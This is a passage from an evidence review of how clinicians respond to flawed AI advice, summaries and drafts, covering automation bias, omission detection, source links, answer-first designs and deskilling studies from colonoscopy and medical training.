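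Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive sound recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three blinded physicians scored the participants' reasoning on mostly the same points as in Goh and colleagues' 2024 diagnosis trial.

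| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed recommendations in the other three lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed recommendations.

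Twenty hours of training was therefore not enough to protect against the AI's errors. The training may still have helped, because every participant had taken the course and an untrained group might have done worse. Haste is unlikely to explain the result, since participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while physicians in Goh and colleagues' study took about nine.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Half the cases also contained planted errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If an AI gave flawed advice in one case out of 20, the same loss of 28 points per flawed case would lower the average by only 1.4 points. Most of the trials described so far could not have detected a drop that small, although the patients in the flawed cases would be just as badly affected.

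### Drafts that eased the work and let errors through

Physicians can pass on an AI's mistakes while feeling that it has helped them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

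- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Four of the 18 drafts contained an error, and the 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of these faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. A typical physician therefore sent two or three replies containing an error, or about one in seven. Yet 80% of the physicians said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, 90% found them trustworthy and 75% considered them safe.

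Editing a draft did not prove that a physician had checked it. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the text unchanged, and at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. A hospital that tracked only how often physicians edited AI drafts would have counted the edited replies as reviewed.

Physicians' answers about their workload are hard to interpret for the same reason. The drafts saved them the effort of writing a reply, but the work may also have felt easier because they thought less carefully about the patient.

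Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, physicians may catch a smaller share of errors as AI becomes more reliable. Better AI would still reduce the number of faulty replies sent. If one draft in 20 contained errors, even a physician who missed all of them would send a faulty reply 5% of the time, compared with about 15% in the simulation. The study had no group writing replies from scratch, so it does not show how many of these mistakes physicians would have made without AI.

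### Trusting the AI against the evidence

In the simulation, a physician's bad reply had no consequences. In practice, clinicians see some of their patients again and might learn from the results that an AI is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI label described 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

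The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
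| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of 30 recovered, compared with 14 of 30 of the other patients. The physicians' own choices thus made the labels look right, and they had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but physicians still rated it as moderately effective.

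Being sceptical of AI did little to protect physicians from its errors. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on whom they treated.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. In a clinic, they could also draw on the patient's history and their own training. The experiments also had no comparison group whose labels came from a person. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as AI-based, so the effect may come from labels in general. It could still matter for data synthesis, because if a summary wrongly lists a patient as unresponsive to a drug, physicians may never try the drug again and so never discover the mistake.

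### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions in an AI summary can be harder to catch than false statements. If the summary leaves out a blood thinner that a patient takes, nothing in the text prompts the clinician to ask about it, whereas the clinician can check a false statement that the patient takes one by asking the patient or looking at the medicines list.

Omissions also take more work to find than hallucinations. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. To find hallucinations, the doctors checked the notes' 12,999 sentences against the transcripts. To find omissions, they had to go through all 49,590 sentences of the transcripts, almost four times as many.

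The study found hallucinations in 191 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%). The percentages have different denominators, so counts per note are easier to compare. The average note had 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Errors serious enough to change the patient's diagnosis or treatment made up 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were 286 serious omissions, compared with 84 serious hallucinations.

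Notes written by humans have mistakes too. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that they contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The AI figures combine results from 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. Changing the instructions between two of these versions cut serious omissions in notes on the same 25 consultations from 24 to 10.

A consultation transcript is short compared with a patient's record. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured errors in summaries of longer material. Llama 3.3, an older open-weight language model, wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled the errors.

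| Material summarised | Average length of source | Summary sentences without support | Source sentences omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 sentences | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Clinic conversations | 52 sentences | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| Notes behind a hospital course | 115 sentences | 6.1% | 48.6% |
| Notes behind a discharge summary | 359 sentences | 8.5% | 61.0% |

The omission rates for the hospital notes are high partly because a summary a tenth as long as its source has to leave most of it out. GPT-5 also classified facts as important partly by comparing the source with one human-written summary, and another clinician might have kept different facts. The trend is more informative than the individual percentages. Omissions increased steeply with the length of the source, while unsupported statements increased only a little.

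Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians compare summaries with their sources, mark missing important content and edit the text. Without assistance, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, with individual results ranging from 20% to 70%. They removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. Omissions were therefore not much harder to catch than hallucinations when clinicians had the source and were told to search it. In everyday work, however, clinicians often read the summary to avoid reading the source.

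### Links to sources

Source links, which Scout attaches to every claim, make claims quicker to check but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA cited passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook, and the physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer. The table covers the decisions where following CORA could change the result.

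| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They did not reliably notice when a cited passage was about the right disease and the right drug but did not establish the answer.

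The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. The physicians already knew CORA's answer when they rated the passages, so those who found it persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so it is unclear whether the links did more good than harm.

Links to sources should work better for data synthesis than for medical advice. A clinician can see at once whether a potassium result in a summary matches the laboratory report, but deciding whether a textbook passage justifies a diagnosis takes judgement. Links help much less with outdated claims like those in some of Scout's answers, and not at all with omissions.

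How long checking takes depends on how many links the clinician opens. Opening every link in an answer as long as Scout's audited ones could take up all the time saved. Opening only the five most important links, at ten seconds each, would take less than a minute but leave the rest unchecked.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues, in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. For laypeople, the tool's fluent explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI explained bad advice convincingly, and they resisted such advice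 better than medical students did. But physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation.

Physicians in this study were more resilient to wrong AI suggestions than those in Qazi and colleagues' trial, whose accuracy fell. The tasks differed, and a physician who has seen hundreds of rashes has more experience to weigh against a wrong suggestion than one reading an unfamiliar written case.

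Physicians who answer before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. Everyone in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Answering first can also make physicians reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while others saw them only after recording their own. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so resisting it made their readings less accurate. Everett and colleagues' physicians likewise scored higher on final diagnoses and next steps when the AI went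 first.

Answering before seeing the AI's output did not lengthen the work in Fogliato and colleagues' study, because the radiologists had to examine each image anyway. With data synthesis, however, a clinician who wants to form an independent view of a patient's history has to read the record, which is the work the summary was meant to replace. This took nearly ten minutes per case in the Duke trial. As a compromise, clinicians could review one chart in ten by hand before opening the summary. This approach has not been tested, but it would add only about a minute per chart on average and would show clinicians what the summaries tend to leave out.

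A person and the AI can also judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using existing data from ten sets of decisions, four of them medical. The procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall (3.7 to 5.3). When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. People who had received wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

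The procedure requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If each judgement takes three minutes, that adds an average of 40 to 90 seconds of a colleague's time per case. The procedure works best for questions with a few fixed answers, and it is hard to tell whether two accounts of a thousand-page record disagree.

### Flags for missing content

Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to show clinicians which facts a summary lacks, something neither links nor independent judgement does. A language model scores every sentence of the source for its importance and for how well the summary covers it, and CARE flags those that seem both important and missing. The researchers used labelled examples to set the cut-offs so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions should go unflagged.

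In a preliminary study, the same three clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with CARE's flags.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions found by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

Coverage rose by 28.6 points with no added time, but this measure counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. Counting only the omissions that clinicians marked themselves, coverage rose by 9.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The flags also did not clearly improve the finished summaries. According to an automated check, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper.

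CARE showed about 25 omission flags per review, and GPT-5 labeled fewer than one in five of them as true omissions. The clinicians' own markings were no more precise, so the labels may have been too strict. Still, if most flags require no action, clinicians could start to ignore them, as staff did with most of the Epic sepsis alerts.

The unchanged review time may not hold for long records. To meet its target on the notes behind a discharge summary, CARE has to flag an average of 236 sentences, two thirds of the source. The clinicians in the study spent about eight seconds per source sentence. At that pace, reading the flagged sentences would take 31 minutes. That is longer than the Norwegian physicians with DigiTeam spent on an average patient, including writing the care plan.

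## Whether clinicians lose skills they hand over

Clinicians learn what a complete history looks like largely by reading records, and they need that knowledge to notice when a summary omits a blood thinner. If AI systems do most of the reading, the ability to notice such omissions could fade. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that experienced doctors detected growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

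### The Polish colonoscopy study

The doctor, called an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel lining that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find any:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all colonoscopies

In the adenoma detection rate, a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. The rate also depends on who is examined, since adenomas are more common in men and older people. It is still a widely accepted measure of colonoscopy quality because higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

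In November and December 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the endoscopist's screen during a colonoscopy. The clinics were in a randomised trial, so the system switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues used the clinics' reports to compare colonoscopies from roughly three months before the introduction with those from three months after it. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the AI. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

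| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one patient in every 17. The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The additional growths they missed may therefore have been mainly less dangerous ones, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial drop in their detection.

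### Rival explanations for the fall

The patients differed between the two periods. Those examined without AI after it was introduced were slightly younger (a median of 59 years versus 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45.4% versus 38.0%), which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. However, they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so other differences could remain.

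Workload may also have changed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which could have left doctors hurried or tired. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, freeing the clinics to take patients from their waiting lists. The endoscopists' total workload may therefore have risen much less. The suspension could have mattered more by changing which patients came than by increasing workload.

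The date determined whether the endoscopists used AI, so they did not choose which patients to examine without it. This makes the comparison between days with and without AI fairly trustworthy, but it does not make the comparison with the earlier period any more trustworthy.

The result from days with AI is the hardest to explain as a simple loss of unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. In the Polish clinics, the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the clinics had AI, though chance could explain that difference. If the drop was real, either exposure to AI made the endoscopists less careful even when it was on, or something else, such as a change in the patients, lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, and suggest that exposure to AI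 may also have lowered detection in the control groups of earlier randomised trials, which would have made AI look more useful than it was.

The fall was also uneven. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the clinic that started highest, at 39.7%, while the published totals imply a fall of only 0.8 points at the clinic that started lowest. Regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, would produce this pattern. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

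Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. An endoscopist used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. The difference matters because a doctor can correct a careless habit much faster than relearn a lost skill.

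Several groups of doctors wrote to the journal about the study. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In a later Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is.

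| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after versus before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced endoscopists, three did better after the AI was removed and three did worse. But the trial does not rule out a loss like the Polish one, because at the lower end of the interval, the experienced group's detection rate would have dropped from 28.3% to about 23%. Their detection had also not improved while the AI was on, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

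Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A decline in skill could therefore be real but temporary.

Evidence from Japan fits that explanation poorly. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Like the Polish endoscopists, they alternated between working with and without it. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high rates seemed to improve. However, three years of ordinary practice could have improved their technique enough to hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese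 team wrote that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to allow definite conclusions.

The Polish result remains a reason to check for deskilling, but it is weak evidence that AI generally causes it.

### From spotting polyps to reading records

Spotting an adenoma is largely a perceptual skill, because the endoscopist has to notice a slight change in colour or shape in a moving picture. Data synthesis depends more on knowledge, such as which letters are likely to mention a stopped medicine, where the hospital files test results from elsewhere, and which of forty old diagnoses still matters. This knowledge may well survive a few months without practice better than vigilance does. Clinicians also keep using part of it, because every consultation requires them to judge which facts matter.

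AI takes over more of the work in data synthesis than in colonoscopy. The colonoscopy system marks a video that the endoscopist still has to watch from start to finish. A clinician with a good summary may not open the old notes at all, and so could almost completely stop practicing how to search them. A decline in this skill would also be harder to detect. Colonoscopy clinics can calculate detection rates from their routine reports, but hospitals have no comparable measure of how well someone reads a record.

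No known study has retested clinicians on the original records after taking a synthesis tool away. *Augmentation or erosion?* relies on a single study of unaided performance after exposure to AI, the Polish one. But the review covers only diagnostic AI and omits the Norwegian trial, so it can't rule out the existence of such a study for synthesis tools. The Duke trial doesn't answer the question, because participants who went back to the record alone had used Scout for only five cases, far too few to lose a skill.

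The closest parallel comes from accounting. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Like data synthesis, accounting consists of knowing procedures and where to find things, but the accountants had used their system for much longer than any clinician has used a language model.

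A direct test would be simple but slow. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to use AI summaries for a year or to carry on as usual, and have both groups summarize a few unfamiliar records without AI every three months. Raters would score these summaries for completeness, as they did at Duke. There are enough users to recruit from, since 28% of physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* already used AI to generate chart summaries.

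### Remembering what one has worked out

Leaving notes to an AI scribe may also affect what clinicians remember about their patients from the first day, before any skill has had time to fade. People remember information better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. For example, someone who has to complete the pair "hot – c…" will tend to remember "cold" better than someone who reads both words. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians who use AI scribes may recall less about their patients, but gives no data.

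The same could happen with summaries. A physician who reads in a finished summary that the 74-year-old's falls began a month after his dose went up may have forgotten it by the time a nurse phones that evening. Having to work out the connection from the notes may make it easier to remember. Writing can also prompt new thoughts. A doctor interviewed by the Association of American Medical Colleges recalled that typing notes sometimes brought to mind a question the doctor had forgotten to ask.

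A trial with software engineers gives some indirect support. Lenharo reports that researchers at Anthropic had 52 engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. But the quiz tested what the engineers had learned about programming, which differs from remembering the details of a case.

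For long records, a summary's wider coverage could easily outweigh the generation effect. Nobody can work through 3,050 pages before an appointment, and clinicians can't remember facts they never reached. Someone who reads a complete summary may end up knowing more about the patient than someone who reads a tenth of the notes attentively. Researchers could test this by asking clinicians about their patients a few hours after they prepared with or without a summary.

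### Trainees who may never learn the skill

Surveys show that many clinicians worry about losing skills. In the AMA survey of 1,692 physicians, 88% were at least mildly concerned about it, and those with less than ten years in practice were more concerned than others. mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to 81%* reports from the same survey that 70% worried about skill loss among medical students and doctors in training. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expect deskilling to be among the greatest risks of over-reliance, though the company sells tools for clinical decisions. Neither survey tested whether respondents' skills had changed.

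The concern about trainees is partly different. An experienced physician who stops reading old notes can still draw on the thousands of records they have already read, but someone who trains with summaries from the start may never build up that experience. Educators call this never-skilling, a term from a review of AI in medical education reported by Medical Brief, a medical news site. It would be harder to detect than deskilling because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

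The colonoscopy studies are mildly reassuring about trainees. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and after it was removed they did no worse than before they had used it. But they were still learning. By the last phase, an average of almost two years had passed since their first colonoscopy in the trial, and they might have improved more without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. With only six people, differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

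Wang and Fang (2026), in *AI-assisted vs. textbook-based vs. blended learning for acute abdomen diagnosis*, examined diagnostic reasoning more directly. They reviewed ten decisions by each of 72 emergency interns in Fuzhou, China, about patients with sudden abdominal pain. Some interns had relied mainly on textbooks, some mainly on language models, and some on both.

| | Textbooks | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
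| Interns | 27 | 21 | 24 |
| Average assessment score beforehand (0–100) | 68.2 | 73.7 | 76.5 |
| First diagnosis correct | 73.0% | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| Urgent condition missed | 13.7% | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Other wrong diagnosis | 13.3% | 3.3% | 6.2% |

Interns who used both AI and textbooks did best, but they had also scored highest before the rotation. The interns chose how they learned, and those who combined sources may already have been more diligent. When Wang and Fang compared interns with similar backgrounds, the advantage of AI alone over textbooks shrank to 6.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The advantage of combining the two remained, at 12.3 points, but that comparison included only 13 pairs of interns.

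The grouping is also questionable. Wang and Fang state that everyone in the two AI groups used AI at least weekly, yet 13 of those 45 interns reported only occasional use. Some of the cases were simulated, and all came from one hospital.

The interns could use their chosen resources while making the decisions, so their results show how well they diagnosed with help. The researchers report no test in which everyone worked without AI, and the results can't distinguish an intern who had learned a great deal from one who had copied a good suggestion. Interns who relied on AI alone missed urgent conditions as often as those with textbooks, which is a reason not to assume that the AI group had learned to recognise these conditions.

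### Skills that can go and skills that can't

Medicine has given up many skills without harm. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because the newer techniques could also deal with many of the complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, but it suggests that clinicians can reasonably let a skill go if the new method can also be used to fix its own failures.

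van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, describe the change as "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame so closely can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel lining or on deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

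How much an absent AI matters depends on how often clinicians work without it:

average change = (1 − u) × gain with AI − u × loss without AI

Here u is the share of work done without AI. The gain in the table comes from *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), which covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a gain of 4.9 points relative to the hospitals without it. The loss in the table is the 6.0 points from Poland.

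| Share of colonoscopies without AI | Average change in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | +4.7 points |
| 10% | +3.8 points |
| 45% | 0 |
| 60% | −1.6 points |

The break-even point of 45% is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different countries and kinds of patients. The Polish clinics' own figures would give no break-even point, since detection there was lower on days with AI too. The formula also uses a fixed loss, although people who hardly ever work without AI would probably lose more. A larger loss would change the average little if the AI rarely failed. If it failed 2% of the time, even endoscopists who found nothing without it would lower a 28.4% detection rate by only about 0.6 points, far less than the gain.

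Such an average doesn't help patients who come on the day of a failure. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, mentions cyberattacks, which can shut down a hospital's systems without warning. All its clinicians would then lose AI at once, and possibly the electronic record too.

For data synthesis, the calculation leaves out the most important use of the skill, which is checking the AI's summaries. Clinicians need the skill for this even if the AI never breaks down. Suppose that a clinician working by hand misses an important fact for 7 patients in 100, while AI summaries omit one for 10 in 100. A clinician in good practice might notice half of those omissions, about the share that clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found without flags. That leaves 5 patients with a missing fact, which is better than working by hand. If the same clinician loses practice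 and notices only a quarter, 7.5 patients are affected, which is slightly worse than working by hand.

All of these numbers except the half are invented. The example shows that clinicians could safely stop practising chart review only if summaries became so complete that missed omissions hardly mattered, or if another system reliably caught the omissions. Better models will probably make stopping safe for simple records first. Whether they will do so is much less clear for a patient with a thousand pages of notes, where even a careful clinician has trouble telling whether a summary is complete.

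### Safeguards and the evidence for them

In *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, Diaz (2026) reports that hospitals have started to add measures to preserve physicians' skills. No trial has yet shown that any of the measures researchers most often propose preserves how well physicians perform without AI. Mori told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off, which van de Sande and colleagues recommend in either routine work or simulation. The Polish study was an accidental test of this. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, yet their unaided detection fell. In Japan, endoscopists who also worked both with and without AI showed no decline. Practice may work better if clinicians get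 feedback on what they missed, which they don't get on an ordinary day without AI.

Clinicians who prepare one chart in ten by hand to guard against the AI's omissions would also get this practice in chart review. They would get the feedback by comparing their own account with the AI summary.

van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate figures. This would at least reveal a decline, but it takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each after the introduction, so such an audit can monitor a large department but not an individual doctor. For data synthesis, hospitals would first have to agree on what to measure, and pay someone to score it.

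Most proposals for trainees would delay their use of AI. The doctor interviewed by the AAMC thinks trainees should learn to write notes before using an AI scribe, and should tell the AI their own diagnosis before it comments. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for sessions without AI and formal tests of competence during endoscopy training. They note that professional societies are already writing guidelines for training with AI, although evidence is scarce.

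In the Marburg student trial, some students kept a correct diagnosis that ChatGPT contradicted, which gives some support for having trainees answer before consulting the AI. That is a benefit during the task, and nobody retested the students later without ChatGPT. In data synthesis, trainees could write their own summary of a record and then have the AI point out what they left out. This would save no time on those charts, so a hospital would have to count the hours as teaching.
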